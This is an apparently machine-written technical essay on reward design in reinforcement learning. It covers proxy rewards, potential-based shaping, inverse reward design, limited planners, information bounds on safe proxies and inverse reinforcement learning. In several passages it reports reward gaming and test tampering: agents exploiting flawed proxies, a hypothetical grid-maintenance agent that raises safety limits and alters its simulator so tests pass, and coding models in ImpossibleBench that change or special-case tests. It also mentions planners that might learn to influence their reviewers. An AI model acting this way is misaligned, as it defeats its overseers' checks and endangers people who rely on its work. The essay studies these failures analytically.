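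Which steps lead to a result depends on the environment, so a reward for those steps contains assumptions about the environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study how much damage this can do. They distinguish *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which people want only as means. The *true reward* $r$ expresses the terminal goals, and the *proxy reward* $\hat r$ is what the designer gives the agent. The proxy *conflates* reward and value to degree β if

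$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants are there because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount everywhere doesn't change which policies are best. What matters is that the proxy mixes in some of $V^*$, the optimal value, which is high wherever good things are likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward per step instead of discounted return, so $V^*$ here measures how much a state's future rewards exceed that average in total.

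Their example has three states. One can think of a prospector who searches for gold, pays to dig when he finds a promising spot, collects the gold and goes back to searching. Searching has a reward of 0, digging −1 and collecting $M$, a large number. On each step of searching he has a small chance ε of finding a spot. From digging he can move on to collecting or stay and keep digging, and collecting always leads back to searching. A full cycle therefore takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average. With $M$ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

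| State | True reward | Optimal value, compared with searching | Proxy with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digging | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Collecting | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The best policy earns a true reward of 99 in a cycle of 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Under the proxy, the same policy earns about 1.0 per step, but digging forever earns 1.9. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore digs forever and never collects gold. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

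Marklund and colleagues also consider a proxy that is correct everywhere except at the digging state, where it pays $M$/20. Staying there earns $M$/20 on every step, while a full cycle earns $M$/20 + $M$ over 1/ε + 2 steps. Staying is better if the cycle takes more than 21 steps, which happens when ε is below 1/19. $M$ cancels out, so making the gold more valuable doesn't help if the proxy for digging rises in proportion.

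By their first theorem, if the degree of conflation stays above any fixed minimum, however small, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is the worst possible one when $M$ is large enough and ε is small enough. The environment is chosen after the amount of conflation is fixed, but in any one environment of this kind, a small enough degree of conflation is harmless. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/$M$, or about 2% in the table, so a designer who doesn't know both ε and $M$ can't calculate it.

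The example also has a geometric explanation. Since finding gold takes so long, no policy can collect it on more than about 1% of steps. The set of possible visit frequencies is therefore almost flat in the gold direction, and tilting the reward slightly moves the optimum to another corner.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some low-reward states on the way to them are easy to revisit, but they have proved it only for the three-state case. They point to a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could reach that goal only once but could collect the learned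 reward for the top rung at every time step.

### Learning value from human choices

The learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* probably resulted from how such systems interpret people's choices. In the standard method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits rewards to their choices on the assumption that the chance of choosing a clip depends only on the total reward within the clips. But someone may well prefer a clip that ends near the key to one that ends far from it because of what will probably happen next.

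Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value of a clip's last state to the rewards before it. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward then cancels out, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states that follow. The algorithm treats this as a difference in reward. If the comparisons link all the states and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, whatever the true reward was. In the prospector's case, if ε is small, an agent that maximises the learned reward will dig forever whenever $M$ exceeds a number slightly above 1.

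With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value. This result depends on people judging clips by what is likely to follow, which seems plausible but won't be true of every comparison. Van Roy describes a possible remedy in which a reward function and a value function are fitted to the choices together, so that expectations about the future don't all have to count as reward.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

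Designers can use what they know about the means without corrupting the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a method known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state. For every step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

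Over a whole course of events, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes. The potential of each state after the first appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it takes its next step, and discounting gives both the same weight. Only the starting state's potential is left. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. (If the process stops after $T$ steps, a last term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, so the designer should set the potential of final states to zero.)

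The proof uses no transition probabilities, and Φ can be badly wrong without changing which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also show that an extra reward of any other form may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Potential-based shaping thus supports a limited kind of independence, since a designer can add hints of this form to a correct reward without knowing what environment the agent will act in.

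The optimal value function makes a good potential. With no garden penalty, the delivery robot's optimal values are 9 at the depot, 10 in the garden, 8.1 in the first stretch of corridor and 0 at the customer's door. Entering the garden now earns a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and entering the corridor earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. Every later step earns 0. The garden route is still better by 1.71, but the whole difference appears on the first step, so the robot can choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

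If the robot could also wait in the garden, adding the same values directly as rewards would stop it from ever delivering. Waiting would earn 10 on every step, for a return of 100, while delivering from there would earn 20, 10 for the garden and 10 for the parcel. With shaping, waiting in the garden earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on every step, for a return of −10, while delivering earns 10 − 10 = 0. The robot is rewarded for moving to a better state, but cannot collect that reward repeatedly by staying there. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also contrasts rewarding the potential itself with rewarding improvements in it.

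In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal. A potential-based reward would have removed the incentive to circle because, ignoring discounting, the agent would lose as much reward riding away as it gained riding back.

The hint can instead go in the initial guesses that a learning algorithm makes about the values of actions. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an algorithm makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with guesses raised by the potential. A designer who knows a good route can therefore put that knowledge in those guesses and use the reward only to express the goal.

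### What people write when asked for a goal

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed fifteen people without AI expertise videos of a machine doing three simple tasks: moving a suitcase, stacking blocks and driving a passenger in a battery-powered car. After watching each task, the participants tried to write objectives that would produce the same behaviour, once by listing the facts that should be true at the end and once by filling in a table of scores for combinations of facts and actions. Rani and colleagues checked the scores by running value iteration on them.

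They expected people to do better with goals than with rewards, but in the main study only 17.8% of the goals were correct, compared with 46.7% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include intermediate facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" in a task that ends with the suitcase on the floor. This made the goal impossible to achieve.

Rani and colleagues ran two follow-ups to find out why:

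| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos highlight facts that stop being true | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The early advantage of rewards seems to have come largely from the videos and the form of the task. When another 15 people predicted behaviour from a given objective, they did about equally well with goals (93.3%) and rewards (91.1%). People still found rewards harder to write, taking about 80% longer and rating the workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals.

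These numbers come from small groups and provide little evidence about independence, because Rani and colleagues tested each reward only in the environment where the person had written it. In the main study, 35.6% of the rewards were correct but had more non-zero scores than necessary. Some of those scores may have described the route in the video, and nobody tested them on a different map. The tasks were also deterministic and the robot could not get stuck in a loop, so a reward for holding the suitcase was much less dangerous than it would be in an environment where the robot could collect it forever.

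### Treating the written reward as evidence

If people write rewards with a particular environment in mind, an agent can take that into account. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of as its definition. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment the designer was considering:

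$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp\big(\kappa \times \text{true return of the proxy's behaviour there}\big)$$

The number κ expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer was thinking of the building with the four-step corridor and chose between writing a garden penalty of 0 and one of 3. The true penalty could be 0, 3 or 6, each equally likely beforehand, and κ is 1. Writing 3 sends the robot down the corridor, for a true return of 7.29. Writing 0 sends it through the garden, for a true return of 9 minus the true penalty. The chance that the designer writes 3 is 0.15 if the true penalty is 0, 0.78 if it is 3 and 0.99 if it is 6. After seeing a written penalty of 3, the robot should give these true penalties probabilities of 8%, 41% and 51%. The written 3 is not special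 evidence for a true penalty of 3, because a written penalty of 6 would have led to the same behaviour in that building.

In the building with the eleven-step corridor, the garden route is worth 9, 6 or 3, depending on the true penalty, and the corridor is worth 3.49. The garden is worth 4.70 on average, so a robot that maximises its expected return still crosses it. Knowing that the reward is uncertain doesn't make the robot cautious, because planning for the average return is the same as planning with the average reward. To make the agent cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The garden's worst case is 3, which is less than the corridor's 3.49, so the robot takes the corridor.

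"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for maps of dirt and grass, and the agent then has to reach a target on maps where about 5% of the squares are lava. An agent that takes the reward literally may walk through the lava, because the designer never thought to penalise it. An agent using inverse reward design reasons that any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps, so it treats lava as possibly very bad and goes round it. The method also worked when the agent had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical features of each square. It worked less well when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as a target.

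An agent that avoids everything the designer didn't consider will also avoid unexpected good things, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer more questions. The true reward also has to be among the possibilities the agent considers. Finally, the calculation requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written, which is slow in large environments.

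The agent also has to know which environment the designer had in mind. If the designer chose a garden penalty of 3 for the four-step corridor, where that penalty keeps the robot out of the garden, the choice suggests that the true penalty is above 1.71. If the designer chose it for the eleven-step corridor, where the robot crosses the garden anyway, the choice suggests that the true penalty is below 5.51.

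## Does the right reward depend on how well the agent plans?

A designer who sets a garden penalty of 3 for the four-step corridor assumes that the robot's planner looks far enough ahead to find the delivery at the corridor's end. If it doesn't, the penalty won't keep the robot out of the garden. Many practical planners stop after a fixed number of steps because the number of possible futures grows quickly with each step.

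### A robot that looks two steps ahead

Suppose the robot can stand still or move, and that it adds up discounted rewards over the next two steps, takes the best first action, and then plans again. From the depot, it can reach the delivery in two steps through the garden, which is worth 9 − $p$ with a penalty of $p$. Two steps along the corridor earn no reward, so the corridor is worth 0, the same as standing still. The robot therefore crosses the garden at any penalty below 9, although crossing is a mistake by the designer's reward once the penalty exceeds 1.71.

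| Steps the robot looks ahead | Penalty that keeps it out of the garden | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any above 0 | Corridor or standing still, with no preference |
| 2 or 3 | Above 9 | Corridor or standing still, with no preference |
| 4 or more | Above 1.71 | Corridor |

The one-step robot is the easiest to keep out of the garden, because it can't see where the garden leads.

The designer could keep the penalty at 3 and reward progress by adding 4 for each step further into the corridor. The corridor now looks worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 to the two-step robot, against 6 for the garden, so it goes down the corridor and eventually delivers the parcel. Even if it can turn round, doing so would earn at most 3.6 within its two steps.

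Given the same reward, a better planner with no limit on how far ahead it looks never delivers. Delivering by the corridor is worth 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 7.29 = 18.13, but walking back and forth between the depot and the first stretch of corridor earns 4 on every other step, which comes to 4/(1 − 0.81) = 21.05.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. If the potentials are the optimal values, the best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so a planner of any depth chooses correctly. One reward can therefore work for both weak and strong planners in a known building. But the designer has to solve the planning problem first to find the optimal values.

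### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turn the choice of a reward for a particular agent into an optimisation problem. They start with an agent $A$, a set of rewards it could use, a range of environments, and a *fitness function* $F$ that scores the agent's whole history $h$. Fitness expresses what the designer (or evolution) wants. The *optimal reward* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it:

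$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h) \mid A \text{ learns from } r\big]$$

Nothing in the definition requires $r^*_A$ to resemble $F$.

In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step after a drink. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for having eaten. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst.

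The agent performed best when being thirsty earned 0.04 less reward than not being thirsty, and performance fell quickly when this penalty was larger or smaller. Under some rewards, the agent spent much more of its life not thirsty, but found water so attractive that it seldom ate. A perfect planner with a correct map would need no thirst penalty, because it could work out that drinking makes eating possible. The penalty saves a slow learner from having to learn this again in each environment.

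In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) test the idea on agents with specific limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. Sorg and colleagues add a bonus for actions the bird hasn't taken recently in its current location, then search for the best weighting of the two.

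When the bird can see the worm, it never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead. At a depth of eight, the bonus no longer helps. At depth 0, the bird acts at random, so no reward can help. At depths in between, the best reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

They also tested a bird that plans as far ahead as it likes but can't see a worm until it reaches it. Two further experiments gave an agent a faulty model of its surroundings. In the *dark room*, the agent can't tell two neighbouring squares apart. In the *windy* world, a fan blows it away from the food, and its model can't represent the link between the wind's direction and the food's position. The table shows worms eaten per thousand steps:

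| | Unseen worm | Dark room | Windy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Designer's own reward | 0.009 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Comparison agent without the limitation | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

(In the last two columns, the comparison agent goes around the difficult squares.) With the designer's own reward, the first bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far worse than acting at random. A planner that relies on a wrong model can apparently repeat the same useless plan indefinitely, while random movement sometimes reaches a worm.

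In the dark room, the agent with the designer's reward kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalised places where the agent's recent predictions had been wrong, so the agent learned to walk around the room. Almost the same reward weights were best in the windy world, and one set of rounded weights worked well in both. In these two small environments, the right reward depended more on the agent's weakness than on the environment.

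### Does this refute independence?

The designer's goal seems to have stayed the same in these experiments. The designer wanted worms throughout, and the bonus for novelty was a setting that made a poor planner work better. A reward can be used to state what someone wants or to guide a particular agent's behavior, and only the first use can be independent of the planner. But the reward in an MDP is the one the planner receives, so a designer with a limited planner also has to choose a reward that guides that planner well.

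The stricter test requires two planners for which no single reward works. The two rooms with two buttons from Abel and colleagues' proof about environments provide an example, in which swapping the buttons forced Alice to swap her rewards for the rooms. Suppose both planners are in the first building, but one has a map of the second. The planner with the wrong map believes that the correct presses lead to room 2, so Alice must reward room 2 to get them, while the planner with the right map needs a reward for room 1. As before, she can avoid this conflict by rewarding the presses themselves. A wrong map has the same effect as a different building, so whatever makes the reward depend on the environment can also make it depend on the planner.

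Even small imperfections in planning can change the effect of a reward. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* considers a leader who places rewards to influence a follower, such as a network defender who sets up fake targets for an attacker. The best placement often leaves the follower nearly indifferent between the behavior the leader wants and some other behavior. The outcome then depends on how the follower breaks ties or on its occasional mistakes.

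Suppose a robot chooses each route with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$, so that better routes are more likely but not certain. A garden penalty of 1.72 is enough to keep a perfect planner out of the garden, but this robot would still cross it on 49.7% of trips. At a penalty of 6, it would cross on 1.4%. However, a penalty that protects against bad planning in one layout can lead to the wrong route in another. If the true penalty is 3 and builders lengthen the corridor to eleven steps, the garden is the right route, worth 6 against 3.49 for the corridor, but a perfect planner with a written penalty of 6 would avoid it.

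### The discount factor's two jobs

The discount factor γ represents how much a delay matters to the designer. It also limits how much predictions about the distant future can affect the plan, which is useful when the agent's model of its environment is inaccurate.

Suppose the robot can either deliver the usual parcel through the garden, with no penalty, for a return of 9, or take a service lift to a customer on a higher floor, where it earns 30 on the tenth step. With γ = 0.9, the lift job is worth 0.9⁹ × 30 = 11.62 according to the robot's map. But the map is based on a few lucky trips and leaves out a 10% chance, on each of the first nine steps, that the lift traps the robot for good. With that risk included, the job is worth only 4.50. A robot that plans with γ = 0.9 chooses the lift. One that plans with γ = 0.8 values the lift at 4.03 and the garden at 8, so it chooses the garden. Because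 it plans with a lower γ than the designer's 0.9, it gets a higher expected return as measured with the designer's γ.

If the map had been accurate, the lower discount factor would have made the robot choose the worse job. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis analysed this tradeoff in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). Their bound on the loss has two parts. One grows as the planning discount factor falls below the designer's, because the agent neglects later rewards. The other shrinks, because fewer policies are optimal under at least one possible map, which leaves less room for errors in the map to lead the agent to a bad one. Statisticians limit a model's complexity for the same reason when they have little data. As the agent gathers data, the best planning discount factor rises towards the designer's.

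An engineer who finds a discount factor of γ = 0.8 in a working robot therefore can't tell whether its designer valued earlier rewards more or was compensating for an inaccurate map. In the second case, reusing the value in a better planner would keep a correction that the new planner doesn't need.

### Tuning a reward to one learning algorithm

Designers can adjust rewards, deliberately or not, to suit the peculiarities of a learning algorithm. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for doing so deliberately. An inner process trains the agent on a blend of the designer's primary reward and hints, using its own discount factor. An outer process adjusts the blend and the discount factor until the resulting policy does well by the primary reward alone. The outer process can reduce a harmful hint's weight to zero.

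The method can also correct for flaws in the algorithm. *Policy-gradient* methods change a policy in small steps that seem to raise its return, but a popular version leaves out part of the discounting, so its steps go in slightly the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues prove that some combination of reward and discount factor makes the flawed version produce the correct updates, if the reward's form is flexible enough. That reward would be wrong for an algorithm without the flaw. They also show that potential-based shaping doesn't change the average update of these methods and can make individual updates noisier. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but a limited planner or learner may not find them, and the paper examines settings in which shaping often makes performance much worse.

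Most designers tune the reward by hand, trying one, watching the agent and trying again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed with computational experiments that this can overfit the reward to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works badly with others. They found similar overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions.

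The experts typically scored each state and action by how good it was relative to the others, but the agent maximises the sum of these scores over time. A designer might well give a generous score to being hungry but not thirsty, because it is better than being hungry and thirsty. An agent can then collect that score for most of its life by staying near the water, as some did in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Trial and error with a weak learner may not expose the mistake, because the learner may not find the bad policy during the trial.

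Some designers change the reward as the learner improves. In Devidze's (2024) *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an expert keeps adapting the rewards to the learner's current policy. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime instead of searching for the best one beforehand. Neither method relies on a designer finishing the reward before the planner starts.

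### When better planning lowers the true reward

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. If so, better planners should make reward design easier. But the conjecture assumes that the designer can give the agent the true reward. When the agent has only a proxy, better planning also makes it better at finding where the proxy is wrong.

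Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They gave agents faulty rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and epidemic response. They varied the agents' abilities by changing the size of their neural networks, their training time, and the precision of their actions and observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one.

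In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true reward depends on the average journey time, and the proxy reward depends on the average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, because merging slows down the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never arrived. The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so it would have been hard to predict from the smaller agents. These agents were all small by later standards, and the experiments don't show how often such jumps happen in larger systems.

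A reward learned from data can fail in the same way, even if it passes its tests. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but that no fixed level of error is low enough for every set of data. Suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except at a loading bay, where it gives 20 instead of 0. If the loading bay appears in one of every thousand examples, the average error is only 0.02. But a strong planner will go to the loading bay as often as it can, so most of its experience will be in the one place where the reward is wrong.

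### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how closely a proxy must match the true reward to be safe when a very capable planner pursues it. Their earlier work on means and ends looked at one kind of error in the proxy. Here they treat all errors alike and measure how much information the proxy must contain.

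In their model, the agent chooses a policy and the environment produces an *outcome*, which can be an entire history of observations. The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent has learned exactly how the environment turns policies into outcomes, and it maximises a proxy $\hat r$. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend on the agent's actions only through the outcome.

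Two baselines define a catastrophe:

- The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best average true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward chosen with no information about the true one. Such an agent could rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary.

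Marklund and colleagues focus on cases where $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. In such cases, only a skilled agent can cause harm.

Their first theorem gives the least information about $r^*$ that $\hat r$ must contain if the agent's average true reward is to reach $V^\dagger$:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

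Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. An outcome's *attainability* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest attainability of any outcome. The function $d(a\|b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures in bits how far apart two probabilities are.

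The formula is easier to understand in a simplified case. Suppose each outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and we sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, each containing those the agent can reach in one possible environment. The agent will face only one of these environments, and the proxy doesn't reflect which. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the outcome the proxy ranks highest in each group therefore has to be safe in about half of the groups. If safe outcomes are rare, this takes some information for every group, so the total is a million times the amount needed for one.

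| Share of outcomes that are safe | Attainability | Bits needed for a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 9 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 9 billion |

The information required only about doubles when safe outcomes become a thousand times rarer, but it grows a thousandfold when outcomes become a thousand times harder to attain. If people supply this information by comparing pairs of outcomes picked without regard to the true reward, each answer gives at most one bit, so the case in the last row would require at least nine billion answers.

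Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes tests on a simulator. Most cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent therefore raises the limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of power cuts but risks a catastrophic blackout.

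Coding models already exploit tests in less dangerous settings. Marklund and colleagues point to *ImpossibleBench* (2026), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, which gives language models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by changing the tests or writing code that recognises them, and capable models often do. The benchmark measures how readily models exploit a scoring rule, but not whether doing so would ever cause a catastrophe.

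### What the theorem assumes

The proof takes the independence claim as a premise. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, meaning that the designer writes the reward without knowing which environment the agent will discover. In the simplified case, a designer who knew the attainable group would need only about 9 bits instead of 9 million.

Real designers know a great deal about the world, and the assumption allows for this because whatever the designer and agent both know beforehand can go into the range of possible environments. The assumption excludes only what the agent learns later that the designer didn't know when writing the reward. A delivery robot in a mapped building will learn very little of this kind, but a system built to discover new chemistry or new software flaws could learn a lot.

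A separate assumption, that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, is harder to accept. People's values developed in the world they live in, and they already have much of what they care about, such as being alive and having electricity. If good outcomes tend to be easier to attain than bad ones, a safe proxy may need less information.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is plainly false of human preferences. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into classes whose members all have the same true reward. The bound then depends on how likely it is that at least one outcome in a class is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together. But if a class contained ten million outcomes, each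 independently attainable with a chance of one in a million, an agent could almost certainly reach at least one of them, and the bound would fall from 9 million bits to about 9. Whether safety requires a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends largely on how broad the classes of equally good outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

The estimate for the coding agent also seems too high. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But if many outcomes are safe, picking out any one of them takes far less information than describing a particular one in full. For the second factor in the formula to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as one in 2 to the power of sixteen trillion.

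Finally, the theorem covers only rewards on outcomes. The grid would be fine if the agent did nothing, but a reward on outcomes can't simply specify that, because doing nothing produces different histories in different environments. An ordinary MDP reward $R(s,a)$ can be highest for doing nothing, so that a planner of any strength chooses it. But a designer has to know the right actions to reward them, and many people want a superhuman planner precisely for problems where they don't know them.

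### Limiting the planner

A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns an agent that maximises the proxy less strongly. It starts from a default mix of policies $P_0$, all equally good as far as an uninformed designer can tell, and pays a cost for moving away from it. Its probability of using policy π becomes

$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

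where $\hat f(\pi)$ is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the *optimisation pressure*. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to the default, and as λ grows it approaches full maximisation.

Suppose half the policies have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5, and nearly all the rest have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.7. One policy in a million exploits a flaw and gets a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 0.

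| Optimisation pressure λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.00 |

Moderate pressure shifts the agent towards the better half of the policies. At higher pressure, the rare exploit dominates, and most of the loss comes suddenly, between pressures of 5 and 7. Testing the agent up to a pressure of 5 would have shown only a slight decline.

The theorem shows that if the default policies differ in true value, some proxy and some positive λ do better than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. It doesn't give a method for finding λ or the size of the gain. The proof uses a proxy that is mostly noise with a small component of the true reward, so the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. Developers already apply limits of this kind when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop its training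 early. But if the safe amount of optimization pressure depends on the proxy's flaws, they can't choose the reward and the planner's strength separately.

### Revising the reward after seeing the plans

The bound applies to a reward the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the reward continually could make the designer's job easier. The designer could comment on what the agent does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what people want. The proxy would then depend on the environment, so the bound would no longer hold. The designer would only need to judge the plans the agent finds, rather than prepare for every group of outcomes it might have reached.

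Suppose the agent shows each plan to a reviewer before acting, and after a rejection offers the next best. A reviewer who makes no mistakes will need to see about ten plans if one in ten is safe, and about a million if only one in a million is. A reasonably good proxy therefore still saves the reviewer most of the work.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they accept every safe plan and mistakenly accept 1% of unsafe ones. If one plan in ten is safe, about 92% of accepted plans are safe. If only one in a million is safe, just 0.01% of accepted plans are. A stronger planner makes this problem worse if its plans are harder to understand, or if it learns to influence the reviewer.

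Each correction also depends on the planner whose behavior exposed the flaw. A designer who sees the robot pacing the corridor to collect progress bonuses can remove that incentive, but learns nothing about plans the robot hasn't yet found. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually patch any single failure once it is identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A reward revised over years with one planner may therefore need the whole process again when engineers install a better one.

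## Can a reward be inferred from behaviour without knowing the planner?

A designer who can't write down the right reward may try to infer it by watching someone who already does the task well. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). An IRL algorithm reverses planning by taking an environment and a policy and returning a reward. To do this, it needs a model of how the person gets from rewards to actions.

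Suppose a human courier carries parcels through the delivery robot's building and usually takes the corridor. We know that a delivery is worth 10 to the courier and want to infer the courier's own penalty $p$ for entering the garden. The garden route is worth 9 − $p$ and the corridor 7.29. If the courier plans perfectly and always takes the corridor, we learn only that $p$ is at least 1.71.

A courier who sometimes errs reveals more, provided we know how the errors arise. The usual model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. Here $Q$ is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If the courier takes the corridor on 90% of trips, then β($p$ − 1.71) = ln 9, or about 2.20. Other assumptions about the courier give other penalties:

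| Assumption about the courier | Inferred penalty |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, β = 1 | 3.91 |
| γ = 0.9, β = 2 | 2.81 |
| γ = 0.8, β = 1 | 5.08 |
| γ = 0.9, β = 1, looks only two steps ahead | 11.20 |

The trips are the same in every row. If the robot is given the inferred penalty and works in the building with the eleven-step corridor, where any penalty above 5.51 keeps it out of the garden, it will cross the garden under the first three assumptions and avoid it under the last. *Human irrationality* (2021) has a similar example, in which a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made the reward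 easier to infer.

### Planner–reward pairs

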